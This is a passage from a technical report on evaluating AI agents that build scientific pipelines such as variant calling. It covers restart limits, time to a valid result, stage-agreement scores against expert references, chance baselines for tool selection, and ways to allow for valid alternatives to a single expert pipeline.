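| 5 minutes | 47 minutes | 3 | 15.7 minutes |
| 7 minutes | 58 minutes | 5 | 11.6 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 69 minutes | 6 | 11.5 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 129 minutes | 7 | 18.4 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 189 minutes | 7 | 27 minutes |

A 10-minute limit lowers the success rate of a single attempt from 70% to 60% but more than halves the expected time to a valid result. An evaluator should choose the limit using practice runs and measure the time on new ones, because the limit that looks best on ten runs may do so by chance.

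The calculation assumes that

- somebody notices every failure immediately, at no cost,
- each attempt starts clean, and restarting takes no time,
- attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, and
- the ten recorded runs are typical.

If checking an output takes 5 minutes, checking the seven outputs produced under the 10-minute limit adds 35 minutes in total and raises the expected time to a valid result from 11.5 to 17.3 minutes. The agent looks faster to a user who skips the check and retries only after a timeout. That user gets an output after 9.9 minutes on average (69/7), but one output in seven is wrong.

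Computer scientists studied the same problem in the 1990s for algorithms that make random choices and always reach the right answer, but sometimes take very long. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman showed that if the distribution of running times is known, restarting after a well-chosen fixed time minimizes the expected running time. For an unknown distribution, they proposed a sequence of time limits that starts 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and gives an expected running time within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

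*Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) adapts this work to agents with a fixed total budget. The chance of a valid result is pass@k, where *k* is the number of full attempts that fit into the budget. In the invented example, a 60-minute budget allows six 10-minute attempts, each with a 40% chance of failing. The chance of a valid result is therefore 1 − 0.4⁶, or 99.6%, compared with 70% for a single 60-minute attempt.

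### When restarting does not help

Such large gains depend on slow runs being slow by chance. If an alignment always takes 12 minutes, every attempt with a 10-minute limit will fail. Jain and Vedam prove that no fixed limit is best for every distribution of completion times. An evaluator therefore needs data on how often runs still going after 10 minutes eventually succeed.

In estimates from recorded runs of a coding agent, restarting unfinished runs after 16 of 30 calls raised the success rate by 2.3 percentage points with one model, but the whole gain came from a single failed run. With another model, restarting lowered the success rate by 42 points.

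A program that predicts which runs will fail doesn't solve this by itself. Suppose half the runs would fail, and the program correctly identifies 90% of the failures and 90% of the successes. It then correctly stops 45% of all runs and wrongly stops 5%. If the stopped runs are restarted and none succeed, the success rate falls by 5 percentage points. If 80% of them succeed, it rises by 35. Jain and Vedam obtain the same range for a predictor that is always 90% accurate.

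Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, trained a small model to stop runs that seemed likely to fail on real programming tasks. They set it to catch many failures, which meant it also stopped about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded. Restarting the stopped tasks from scratch raised the success rate only from 66.6% to 66.8%. Making the stopped run's code changes available to the new run raised it to 71.8%.

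Wang and colleagues discarded the earlier conversation and kept only the code changes, which the new run did not have to use. Their result therefore need not conflict with *Why Retrying Fails* (2026), which proves in a mathematical model that a clean restart beats a retry that keeps the failed attempt's context.

A job may keep running on the cluster after the agent that started it times out, and a second attempt may duplicate it. Many services accept an idempotency key, a label that lets them recognize a repeated request and carry it out only once. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in 39 of 40 decisions when the description called an extra key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the description called it a "Candidate recovery key". The time to valid result should include time spent finding and canceling leftover jobs.

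### Slow outliers

Agents' running times are usually skewed, with many runs of moderate length and a few very slow ones. Chang and colleagues found running times ranging from seconds to several hours across their ten applications. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) identifies two kinds of heavy run, those with many turns and those with fewer turns but a very long context.

Differences between tasks explain only some of this variation. Zheng and colleagues ran one programming task three times and recorded 222, 259 and 402 seconds, with a completely different solution each time. The resource score of Rabanser and colleagues measures this kind of variation between runs, but not how fast the runs are.

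Letting the model decide the steps seems to make the slow runs slower. *Agent Memory* (2026) compares systems that look up stored information to answer questions. When the steps were fixed, 95% of answers took no more than about 1.3 times the median time. When the model decided how many steps to take, that limit was as high as 5.9 times the median.

An evaluator should therefore report a high percentile as well as the median, but estimating a high percentile takes many runs. Twenty runs have only an 18% chance of including one from the slowest 1%. Raising that chance to 95% takes 299 runs, the same number needed to rule out a 1% failure rate.

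### Time and cost by stage

Total time also depends on when the evaluator stops timing. *MR-MAS* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for Mendelian randomization, which uses genetic variants to test whether, for example, high blood pressure causes heart disease. The system plans the study, prepares the data, runs the analysis, interprets the results, writes a paper and reviews it. The order of the stages is largely fixed, but the agents choose the datasets and write the code.

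This table adds up the first three stages, which end with the statistical estimate, and compares them with the whole process:

| Model | Time to the estimate | Time to the reviewed paper | Total cost | Runs that completed the analysis stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8 minutes | 25 minutes | $7.55 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 12 minutes | 32 minutes | $0.53 | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 47 minutes | 61 minutes | $3.09 | 70% |
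| o1-mini | 70 minutes | 79 minutes | $3.21 | 90% |

Three of these models date from 2024, so the figures are a weak guide to current agents, though the pattern is still useful. With o1, a researcher who wanted only the estimate would have it in a third of the total time. Writing and reviewing the paper took 27% of the time and two-thirds of the money, averaged over the four models.

Every failure happened in the analysis stage. GPT-4o completed the other five stages every time, so Wei and colleagues report a "mean stage success" of 95% for it, but only 70% of its runs completed the whole process. These are completion rates, since a stage counted as successful if it finished without failing.

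If failed runs take as long as successful ones and somebody restarts them, GPT-4o needs about 87 minutes per completed paper (61/0.7) and o1-mini about 88 (79/0.9), so GPT-4o's 18-minute lead almost disappears.

The analysis stage, where the system repairs its own code, was also the slowest on average. In a separate test, a knowledge base of statistical methods and software let the system complete all 60 repair tasks, in about five rounds each. Without it, the system completed 34 and averaged nearly nine rounds.

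### Tools prepared in advance

An agent that handles the same kind of task every day doesn't need to rewrite its code each time. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this in an Amazon warehouse, where an agent follows a written procedure with 44 decision points to find the cause of equipment alarms. In the original system, the main agent passed each decision to a second agent, which wrote new code to query the warehouse's data, usually taking 10 to 20 model calls.

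The researchers had a stronger model write one tool for each decision in advance, test it on labeled cases and repair it. In production, these tools cut the median time per alarm by 42% and the 99th percentile by 41%. The main agent could then call the tools directly, without the second agent. In an offline test with the same model, this cut the median by a further 62% but the 99th percentile by only 30%. Amazon doesn't disclose the actual times.

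The tools also reduced the agent's error rate on 1,500 past alarms, from 1.7% to 0.8% with one model and from 2.8% to 1.8% with another.

Building the tools took a one-time 800,000 tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The tools saved about 8,800 output tokens per alarm, so the savings matched the tokens used to build them after roughly 90 alarms, if tokens from the different models count equally. The system has handled more than 5,000 alarms. For a pipeline needed only once, the time to a valid result would include this preparation and the time experts spent specifying the correct answers for the labeled cases.

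### A fair comparison with an expert

Maldaner and colleagues cite the evaluator METR's estimate that the time horizon of leading models has passed 16 hours, meaning that these models succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. Time horizon is the best-known measure relating agents to human working time, but it doesn't measure how long the agent takes. The agent might finish a 16-hour task in 20 minutes or in two days.

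A direct comparison needs the same starting point and the same finish for both. The expert and the agent should receive the same materials, use the same machine and face the same checker, and the expert's failed attempts should count too. The agent's time must include setup, checking and repair, which often fall to a person. These invented figures are for one new pipeline:

| | Expert alone | Agent, with an expert checking |
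|---|---|---|
| Setting up and describing the task | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Building, including failed attempts | 90 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Checking the result | 10 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Repair, on average | 10 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Total | 120 minutes | 75 minutes |

The agent builds the pipeline 7.5 times as fast as the expert, but the valid result arrives only 1.6 times as fast. Checking takes longer because the expert has to understand a pipeline they didn't design. The 18-minute average for repair could mean that 30% of cases need an hour and the rest need no repair, so the evaluator should show the distribution here too.

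The table also gives the expert's own working time, which falls from 120 minutes to 63 because the expert can do something else while the agent builds the pipeline. A laboratory that is short of experts may care more about this figure than about the total time. The comparison is relevant only for tasks that need a new pipeline, because anyone can run an existing valid pipeline on the next set of reads, whether an expert or an agent built it.

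## How closely do the agent's choices match an expert's?

An evaluator can compare the agent's pipeline with a reference pipeline to look for bad decisions, which the success rate and the time to a valid result don't identify. *Stage agreement* is how closely the agent's components and their order match the reference.

Suppose the expert aligns the reads, sorts them, indexes them, piles them up and calls the variants. The agent aligns the reads, sorts them, calls the variants and then filters out the doubtful ones.

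### Mapping steps to functions

The agent's and the expert's pipelines may use different tools for the same function. For example, "bwa mem" and "bowtie2" both align reads. The evaluator therefore starts by labeling each step with its function. If the components come from a fixed catalog, an expert can list each component's function once.

If the steps are free text, researchers usually compare their meanings automatically. A small language model converts each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and descriptions with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Two steps count as a match if their embeddings' similarity is above a chosen threshold.

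One component can perform several functions. Some variant callers work directly from sorted reads without a separate pileup, so an agent that goes straight from sorting to calling may not have left anything out. A function can also be split across steps, as in the older algorithm of the aligner bwa, which needs two commands to do what bwa mem does in one. A sensible rule is to count functions instead of steps, so that a merged step gets credit for every function it performs and several steps that jointly perform one function count once.

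### Precision, recall and F1

*Precision* is the share of the agent's stages that the expert also used, and *recall* is the share of the expert's stages that the agent also used. If the agent has *a* stages, the expert has *e*, and *m* of them match, then

precision = *m* / *a*

recall = *m* / *e*

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2*m* / (*a* + *e*)

In the example, the aligning, sorting and calling steps match. Precision is 3/4 because the agent added filtering, and recall is 3/5 because it left out indexing and the pileup. F1 is 6/9, or 0.67.

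If the agent's calling program also performed the pileup, four of the agent's five functions match, and precision, recall and F1 are all 0.80. The mapping can change the score this much, so the evaluator should settle it before looking at any results.

The next step is to compare the components and parameters at each matched stage. Suppose the agent aligned reads with Bowtie 2 where the expert used bwa mem, but used the expert's programs for sorting and variant calling. The components then agree at two of the three matched stages. If the agent also set the wrong ploidy when calling variants, only sorting agrees in both component and parameters. These two figures are best reported separately, because a different aligner may be harmless but the wrong ploidy is an error.

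*Fine-Tune an SLM or Prompt an LLM?* (2025) also uses two similarity scores for business workflows, one for the outline alone and one that includes the inputs to each step. The second score requires inputs to match exactly, so "E. coli" and "Escherichia coli" would not match.

### Order and connections

F1 ignores the order of the stages. To account for order, the evaluator numbers the expert's stages from 1 to 5 and lists the numbers of the matched stages in the agent's order. For align, sort and call, this gives 1, 2, 5. The evaluator then finds the longest sequence of rising numbers, skipping any that are out of place, and uses its length instead of *m* in the formulas. Here the whole sequence rises, so the score is still 0.67. If the agent had called the variants before sorting, the sequence would be 1, 5, 2. The longest rising sequence would have two stages, and the score would fall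 to 4/9, or 0.44.

*Kendall's tau* compares the order of every pair of matched stages. If *C* pairs are in the same order in both pipelines, *D* pairs are in the opposite order, and *n* stages match, then

tau = (*C* − *D*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

Kendall's tau runs from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for perfect agreement. The agent's three matched stages form three pairs, all in the expert's order, so tau is 1. Calling before sorting would reverse one pair and lower tau to 1/3. Tau covers only matched stages, so an agent that left out most of the pipeline could still score 1. For that reason, tau should be reported with recall.

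Unlike the previous two measures, *graph F1* takes into account which outputs go to which steps. The evaluator finds the largest set of matched stages with exactly the same connections between them in both pipelines, known as the largest shared subgraph, and uses its size in place of *m* in the formulas. In the example, both pipelines pass aligned reads to sorting. But the agent's pipeline passes sorted reads directly to calling, while the expert's has a pileup in between, so sorting and calling can't both be in the set. The largest set has two stages, which gives a graph F1 of 0.44.

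### Bel Esprit

*Bel Esprit* (Kim, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025) measures the differences between pipelines in another way. The system it describes builds pipelines from more than 70 AI functions. To dub a video into three languages, for example, it extracts the audio, transcribes it, translates the text and generates speech in each language.

The strictest measure is *exact match*, the share of pipelines that fully match the reference. Two ordinary steps match only if they have the same type, function and parameters. Two prompts for a language model match if their embeddings are similar enough, and two scripts match if a language model judges that they do the same job.

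Their other measure, *graph edit distance*, is the smallest number of changes that would turn the agent's pipeline into the reference. Each change inserts, deletes or substitutes one step or one connection. In the variant-calling example, the expert's pipeline has five stages and five connections, because the sorted reads go both to indexing and directly to the pileup, which also uses the index. The agent's pipeline is a chain of four stages with three connections. The natural correction takes nine changes. It deletes filtering and two connections, then inserts indexing, the pileup and four connections. A shorter correction takes only five. It relabels calling as the pileup and filtering as calling, so the existing connection from sorting now leads to the pileup, as in the expert's pipeline. It then inserts indexing and connects it to sorting and to the pileup. The distance is therefore 5,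 but those five changes don't describe what the agent did wrong.

Engineers at aiXplain, the company that built the system, wrote 82 of the 441 reference pipelines, and at least one other expert reviewed each. The other 359 came from a program that generated 500 candidates for people to review and correct.

With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, exact match with the reference rose from 15.7% to 25.1% when the system asked the user to clarify the request. Later additions barely changed exact match, at 25.2%, but lowered the edit distance from 44.4% to 37.0%. Exact match did not reflect this improvement because many pipelines were still one or two changes away from the reference. Most of the remaining differences were substituted steps, often with a wrong parameter or type. Kim and colleagues compared graphs, not outputs, so the 75% of pipelines that differed from the reference would not necessarily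 have failed.

### WorFBench

*Benchmarking Agentic Workflow Generation* (Qiao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced graph F1 and chain F1, the score based on the longest matching sequence. Its benchmark, WorFBench, has 2,146 test tasks, including software function calls, reasoning problems and household chores. For each task, a model receives a description and usually a list of possible actions, and must write the steps and the connections between them.

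Qiao and colleagues match steps by their embeddings, with a similarity threshold of 0.6. Each step can have only one counterpart, so a step that combines several of the expert's steps can match only one of them. For chain F1, they compare the model's sequence with up to 20 valid orderings of the reference graph and keep the best score. This matters when a pipeline has independent branches. For example, if it processes reads from two people, the agent can align either person's reads first.

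Every model did worse on connections than on order. GPT-4 averaged 67% on chain F1 (order) and 52% on graph F1 (connections). These scores are now only of historical interest, but the measures are still in use. *ComfyUI-R1* (2025) applies them to image-generation workflows after checking that every component the model names exists.

GPT-4 also helped write WorFBench's reference workflows. For function-call tasks, the researchers gave it the correct calls, and it worked backward to the steps. They filtered the results automatically and checked the test set by hand. GPT-4's low score therefore measures how well its unaided answers match references it helped write when it had more information. A high score on WorFBench shows agreement with these references, which is weaker evidence of expert-like choices than agreement with pipelines that experts wrote for their own work.

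### WorkflowPerturb

A graph F1 of 0.85 is hard to judge without knowing how much particular mistakes lower the score. In *WORKFLOWPERTURB*, Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested this by damaging workflows in known ways and recording how seven measures changed.

Microsoft's LLEXUS system turns troubleshooting guides into workflows for dealing with outages, and an engineer approves each workflow. When the company changes the model or its instructions, the system may produce a different workflow from the same guide, and somebody must decide whether the new one is safe to use.

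The researchers took 4,973 reference workflows with at least five steps from WorFBench's training data. They used language models to produce nine altered versions of each, 44,757 in total, by deleting, merging or rewording 10%, 30% or 50% of the steps. They inspected 90 of the altered versions by hand and found that 89 had the intended change.

The percentages are nominal because the number of altered steps was rounded up. At least half the workflows have only five or six steps, so a "10%" deletion usually removes one step in five or six.

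This table gives the average scores after the largest changes:

| Measure | What it compares | 50% deleted | 50% merged | 50% reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph F1 | Steps and connections | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Chain F1 | Steps and order | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| Kendall's tau | Order of pairs | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| BLEU | Shared words and phrases | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| GLEU | Shared words and phrases | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
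| BERTScore | Meaning of the text | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.79 |
| Model judge (GPT-4o) | The whole workflow, using a rubric | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.99 |

Rewording doesn't change what a workflow does, so an ideal measure would give the reworded versions a score of 1. Only Kendall's tau and the model judge came close. Rewording lowered graph F1 in 59% of the most heavily reworded cases, to 0.27 in the worst case. The connections had not changed, but some of the new descriptions fell below the study's similarity threshold of 0.8, so the program treated those steps as missing. Using a fixed list to map components to functions avoids this problem.

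Merging steps lowered graph F1 more than deleting steps did, even though the merged steps still described the original actions. Kanda and colleagues count merging as a real loss because each step in their workflows should call one tool. This penalty is misleading for an evaluator who only wants to know whether the agent covered every function.

Several measures also behaved oddly when steps were missing:

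- The model judge's average fell from 0.64 to 0.36 between 10% and 30% deletion, but only to 0.32 at 50%. It noticed that steps were missing but barely distinguished the two larger losses.
- BERTScore rose from 0.68 to 0.72 between 30% and 50% deletion. It compared only as many steps as the shorter workflow had, starting from the beginning, where the deletions had displaced fewer steps.
- Kendall's tau fell to 0.44, although deleting steps doesn't change the order of the others and the formula should still give 1. The averages are close to the share of steps remaining, so the software probably applied an extra penalty for missing steps.

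Kanda and colleagues suggest treating a graph or chain F1 below 0.75 as a warning that steps are missing. That threshold failed to flag 41.6% of the workflows with 30% of their steps deleted, and it wrongly flagged 21.5% of the most heavily reworded ones. The two measures can also disagree. In variant calling, an agent that left out indexing and the pileup but added nothing would have a graph F1 of 0.50, which triggers the warning, but a chain F1 of exactly 0.75, which does not. They advise teams to recalibrate the thresholds on their own workflows, and to require two measures to agree if false alarms are a problem.

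The study did not run any of the workflows, so it did not test whether the scores predict successful execution. It also left out added steps, changes in step order, wrong connections and wrong components.

### Testing one stage at a time

An evaluator can also test a single decision by starting the agent from the expert's intermediate state, for example by giving it the expert's sorted and indexed reads and asking it to continue. Every agent then faces the same situation, and the result shows whether it can do that stage when all the earlier steps are right.

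*SW-A²-Bench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a test of this kind. Four coding agents each turned 35 software projects into components with written descriptions. A coordinating agent then received a larger task, already correctly divided into parts, and had to assign those parts to the right components. The test therefore measured how well the agent assigned the parts, not how well it planned.

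The other way is to let the agent continue from its own intermediate state. This is closer to real use, and it shows whether the agent can notice and repair its own mistakes. But the expert's next step may no longer be correct. For example, if the agent has sorted the reads by name instead of by position, it should sort them again, but the expert's next step is indexing, so a simple comparison would count the repair as an error.

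*AgentEval* (2026) uses a model to score each step after planning, taking into account the inputs that step received, so a step that handles a bad input well does not count as a failure. *Pay for the Fault, Not the Flow* (2026) rejects scoring individual steps because a step that looks wrong can still improve the final result.

*A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) found that two agents did well on separate stages but badly on the whole pipeline. Errors inherited from earlier stages could not explain the lower scores on three of the affected stages, because the tests for those stages didn't depend on earlier outputs. The study suggests that the agents had trouble following long instructions and staying focused over a long task.

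### What would guessing score?

An agent's rate of agreement with an expert means little unless we know how often a simple guess would agree. With four aligners to choose from, random guessing matches the expert's choice 25% of the time, so an agent that also matches it 25% of the time has shown no skill.

If one of *N* candidates is correct, a random choice is right with probability 1/*N*, and a random shortlist of *K* candidates contains the right one with probability *K*/*N*. If *R* candidates are acceptable, the probability that the shortlist contains at least one of them is

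1 − C(*N*−*R*,*K*) / C(*N*,*K*)

where C(*N*,*K*) is again the number of ways to choose *K* things from *N*. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) considers a catalog of 58 tools, of which about four are relevant to each task. A random shortlist of 20 would include at least one relevant tool 83% of the time. A selector that managed 90% would therefore be only slightly better than chance.

Many harnesses show the agent only a shortlist from a large catalog of tools, so an agent may fail to choose the right tool because it wasn't on the list. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, recommend checking separately whether the right tool was listed, whether the agent chose it, and whether it ran successfully.

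They compare a selector with chance by calculating

bits over random = log₂(observed success rate / chance success rate)

Each bit represents a doubling of the selector's success rate relative to chance. In a catalog of 370 functions, a fixed shortlist of 50 contained the right one for 90.8% of requests. A method that adjusted the shortlist's length to each request achieved 90.3% with an average of 7.4 functions. The chance rates are 13.5% and about 2%, so the scores are 2.7 and 5.5 bits. Shorter lists can also help the agent choose. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 93.1% of the time from lists of adjusted length and 87.1% of the time from lists of five.

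The number of candidates also affects comparisons between tests. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), an agent that saw the whole catalog chose correctly 92.4% of the time with 15 tools and 78.2% with 640. Relative to chance, the second result is much better, at 9.0 bits against 3.8. But an agent that was right only 5% of the time with 640 tools would also beat the 15-tool result, with 5 bits, despite being too unreliable to use. The evaluator should therefore always report plain accuracy as well.

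A stricter comparison is with an agent that always chooses the most common component. If experts use bwa mem in 80% of the reference pipelines, a rule that always picks it will be right 80% of the time without looking at the data. An agent that is right 90% of the time has avoided half of that rule's errors:

(accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline) = (0.90 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.5

Previous steps often make the next one even easier to predict. *AutoTool* (2025) measured the uncertainty about an agent's next tool as 3.50 bits, equivalent to choosing among about 11 equally likely tools. Knowing the previous tool reduced this to 2.52 bits, or about 6 tools, and knowing the previous two reduced it to 1.93 bits, or about 4. A good baseline for pipelines is therefore to predict the component that most often follows the previous one. For instance, almost any rule would predict sorting after alignment.

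Recall needs its own baseline because an agent can raise it by selecting more components. An agent that selected all 20 components in a catalog would have perfect recall for a five-stage pipeline, but its precision would be 25% and its F1 0.40.

### Does better selection raise the success rate?

The most direct evidence comes from *Generative Skill Composition for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which varied the skills available to an agent while keeping the agent the same. Skills are packages of instructions and scripts for particular jobs, and the study used a library of 196. Its system, SkillComposer, reads a task and predicts which skills the agent needs and in what order. The researchers gave two coding agents different selections of skills and had them attempt 75 tasks three times each.

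| Skills supplied | Success rate, GPT-5.2-Codex | Success rate, Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 25.8% |
| All 196 | 29.3% | 38.7% |
| Three most similar to the task | 44.0% | 41.8% |
| SkillComposer's selection | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Experts' selection | 51.1% | 48.4% |

The experts' selection of skills more than doubled GPT-5.2-Codex's success rate. Supplying the whole skill library helped much less, although it included every skill the experts had chosen, so precision matters as well as recall.

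The experiment provides less evidence about the effect of small differences in agreement. On 65 real tasks not used to train SkillComposer, its F1 against the experts' selections was 62.9%, compared with 58.5% for choosing the three most similar skills. But SkillComposer's lead in the success table was only three successes in 225 runs with GPT-5.2-Codex and five with Gemini, which is too few to show that the higher F1 made a difference.

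In individual tasks, a lower F1 sometimes went with a better result. For a task on designing a car's cruise control, the experts chose five skills. SkillComposer chose three of those and added one about tuning the controller, so its precision was 3/4, its recall 3/5 and its F1 0.67, as in the variant-calling example. The agent succeeded in all three runs with SkillComposer's selection but in only one of three with the experts'. On a mathematical proof, SkillComposer left out a skill that the experts included, and the agent succeeded in two of three runs with either selection. The researchers picked these cases to illustrate different outcomes, so the cases don't show how common each outcome is.

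A pipeline can closely match a reference and still not run. Alam and Roy (2025), in *From Prompt to Pipeline*, asked three language models, all now old, to write bioinformatics workflows. According to *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* (2026), GPT-4o reached 93% structural accuracy on Galaxy workflows when it had examples to follow, but none of the generated workflows ran without manual correction.

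In *FlowMind* (2026), agreement with the reference graph was a much better guide to whether a workflow would pass the final test. The agent first carried out a task and then wrote a workflow for repeating it. It completed the task in 115 of 200 cases, but only 44 of the workflows from those cases matched the reference graph. About 90% of the 44 passed the final test, and none of the other 71 did. Agreement is probably most informative on tasks like these, where few other graphs would work.

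Chen and colleagues found that selecting components well can also matter less than the quality of the components. The coordinating agent made all the right assignments in 71.5% of tasks when it used components built by Claude Code, and in 65.1% when it used components built by OpenHands. Yet it completed fewer tasks with Claude Code's components (39.2%) than with OpenHands's (46.2%). When all the assignments were right, it completed the task 55% of the time with Claude Code's components and 71% of the time with OpenHands's.

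## What if the agent departs from the expert's pipeline?

Suppose three agents each replace the aligner in an expert's variant-calling pipeline. The first picks an aligner meant for a different kind of read, which puts many reads in the wrong place. The second picks one that works as well as the expert's, and the third picks a newer one that places more reads correctly. All three pipelines get the same agreement score because each matches the expert's components at four of five stages. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to examine their output.

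### The Livermore experiment

Sochat and Milroy compared an agent's variant-calling pipelines with their own, which had the usual five stages and called variants in three samples together. The agent, running on one of Google's Gemini models, tried to build a pipeline for the same goal 21 times, starting from scratch each time. Twenty runs produced a workflow, 19 produced a usable list of variants, and 18 of those lists were identical to the one from the expert pipeline.

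The workflows varied much more, with between 3 and 11 steps and a median of 5. The 20 workflows had ten different layouts when compared by step name, and the agent used up to six names for the same operation. After Sochat and Milroy mapped each step to a standard operation, seven different sequences remained. All 20 workflows aligned the reads, and 18 or 19 had a recognizable step for each of the other four operations. The exceptions were an unfinished run and runs in which the agent combined one operation with another, for instance by sorting the reads inside a different step.

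The agent chose its own file and folder names, so a script that looked for the list of variants in a fixed place could easily have missed it. Sochat and Milroy therefore identified each file by its content. The program bcftools records in each file's header the commands that produced it. They counted a file from the calling command as a list of variants, and a file from the pileup command alone, with no genotypes, as an intermediate. If a run contained several lists, the headers showed which one the agent had made from which, so the script could pick the last.

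Before comparing the lists, the script normalized them:

- The agent's lists included every position the reads covered, and the expert's included only variants. The script removed positions with no variant.
- Deleting any one "CA" from CACACA leaves the same sequence, so the same deletion can appear at several positions. The script moved each one as far left as possible.
- Two variants at one position can share a line or have a line each. The script gave each its own line.

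It then sorted the lists and compared the chromosome, the position, the original letters and the new letters. For the reference, Sochat and Milroy had also installed the same versions of samtools and bcftools that the agent's components used, so exact agreement was a realistic standard. A good pipeline that used a different calling program would probably have produced different results at some positions and failed this test.

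In the one run that produced a different list, the agent had added a quality filter after calling. Its list matched the expert's exactly before filtering, so the filter was the only cause of the difference. The filter removed 230 sites, giving a precision of 1 and an F1 of 0.79, which means the agent kept about 65% of the expert's roughly 660 sites.

Sochat and Milroy count the 230 sites as true variants because they treat the expert's list as the truth. But filters are meant to remove doubtful variants, and the experiment had no independent evidence about whether these were real. If most were sequencing errors, the agent's list was better than the expert's. Sochat and Milroy acknowledge that, in general, an output that differs from a single expert's may be wrong or may be "merely different and still correct".

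Stage agreement would not have predicted these results well. A pipeline with the expert's five stages plus a filter has a stage F1 of 10/11, or 0.91. A pipeline that sorted the reads inside its alignment step, and so appeared to have only four stages, would score 8/9, or 0.89, even if its list was exactly right.

The experiment used one version of one model, one prompt design and one set of tools. The task came from a tutorial, and the model's training data may well have included similar pipelines. Sochat and Milroy did not measure time or cost. They also did not compare genotypes, so a run could count as an exact match even if it reported that someone carried one copy of a variant instead of two.

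### How much difference is acceptable?

Genome centers had this problem long before agents did. *Low concordance of multiple variant-calling pipelines* (O'Rawe, Jiang and colleagues, 2013) reported that different pipelines often disagreed. *Functional equivalence of genome sequencing analysis pipelines enables harmonized variant calling* (Regier, Farjoun and colleagues, 2018) describes a common standard that five US centers later agreed on. Two pipelines are functionally equivalent if they lead to virtually indistinguishable lists of variants when they start from the same raw data and use the same calling program.

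The centers based their numerical standard for "virtually indistinguishable" on laboratory variation. Sequencing the same person's DNA twice gives slightly different data, and the results of two pipelines should differ by much less than that. The table shows how often two lists disagreed, on average.

| Kind of variant | Different centers' pipelines, same data | Same pipeline, DNA sequenced again |
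|---|---|---|
| Single letters | 0.4% | 7.1% |
| Short insertions and deletions | 1.8% | 24.0% |
| Large structural changes | 1.1% | 39.9% |

Before the centers adopted the standard, their pipelines' results differed far more, largely because they used different versions of the GRCh37 reference genome. These were expert pipelines at major institutions, so it would have been questionable to judge the others by whether they matched any one of them.

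An evaluator can use the same approach for agents by measuring how much results vary between repeats of the experiment, and accepting differences from the expert's result that are well below that variation. The filtered list from Livermore differed from the expert's at about 35% of sites, which is far too much for single-letter variants by this standard. The two lists are therefore not equivalent, but the comparison doesn't show which was better.

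Data from families can help to show which pipeline is right when two disagree. Apart from rare new mutations, a child's variants come from the parents, so a variant that neither parent carries is probably an error. Regier and colleagues found that about 0.3% of calls broke the rules of inheritance where two pipelines agreed, and 22–24% where they disagreed. The rates at disputed sites were similar for all the pipelines, so none was clearly better. If an agent's disputed calls broke the rules much less often than the expert's, that would be good evidence for the agent's pipeline.

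### When the expert is wrong

If several agents disagree with the expert in the same place, the expert's work is worth rechecking. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, agents analyzed videos of fruit flies and kept failing one stage on the same few experiments. The researchers found that the reference had flipped the coordinates. In another stage, they found a bug in the experts' code for angles and mistakes in the experts' definitions that several rounds of peer review had missed.

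Where people had labeled the correct answers by hand, the study compared both the agent and the scientist with those labels, so an agent could do better than the scientist. Several agents did better at locating parts of the flies' bodies and at recognizing when a fly was walking.

Where no labels existed, the agent's output had to be within a set tolerance of the scientist's. The researchers chose the tolerances with domain scientists and report that the results are robust to reasonable changes, but halving the tolerance at the stage that computes features of the flies' behavior cut the number of passing runs from 10 of 12 to none. They suggest, but did not try, basing the tolerance on how much two scientists differ when they do the same task.

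### Ways to allow for valid alternatives

One remedy is to collect several reference pipelines and score the agent against the closest. *AgentLens* (2026) does something similar for coding agents by merging two or more successful runs of a task into one graph. Runs that begin the same way share a path until they diverge, so each complete path is a known solution. The graph never includes the run being scored. Successful runs are easy to collect, but a run that passed only because the checker was weak would become a reference too. References written by experts are safer but take much more work. In the fruit-fly pipeline, a single stage takes a scientist anything from a few hours to several months.

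Another remedy is to list the acceptable components for each stage. In *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used language models to find alternatives to the single answer listed for each request in a benchmark of 7,360 requests. They found an average of 5.3 valid combinations of tools per request. Accepting these raised the scores of eight general-purpose search models by 5 to 7 percentage points on average. It also shrank the apparent benefit of training a search model for the benchmark, from 6.4 to 4.5 points for a small model and from 7.2 to 3.8 for a larger one. Part of the benefit had come from learning which of several equivalent tools was marked correct in the benchmark.

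The components in a combination must also work together. Zhu and colleagues rejected combinations in which one tool needed an access token or identifier from a different platform. In genomics, an agent may choose either of two aligners, but it can't give one aligner an index built for the other.

Reliable lists of equivalent tools require human checking. In *ETOM*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2025) started with 2,375 tools and used a language model to compare those with similar descriptions. This produced 145 groups of apparently interchangeable tools. Further checks, including human review of borderline cases, reduced these to 95. If A seems equivalent to B and B to C, the grouping method puts all three together, even if A and C differ. Equivalence can also depend on the goal. Two variant callers may be interchangeable for single-letter variants but very different for indels.

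Both remedies make high scores easier to get. An agent's best match among five references is always at least as high as its match with any one of them, even if it picks components at random, so the evaluator has to recalculate the score that random guessing would get.

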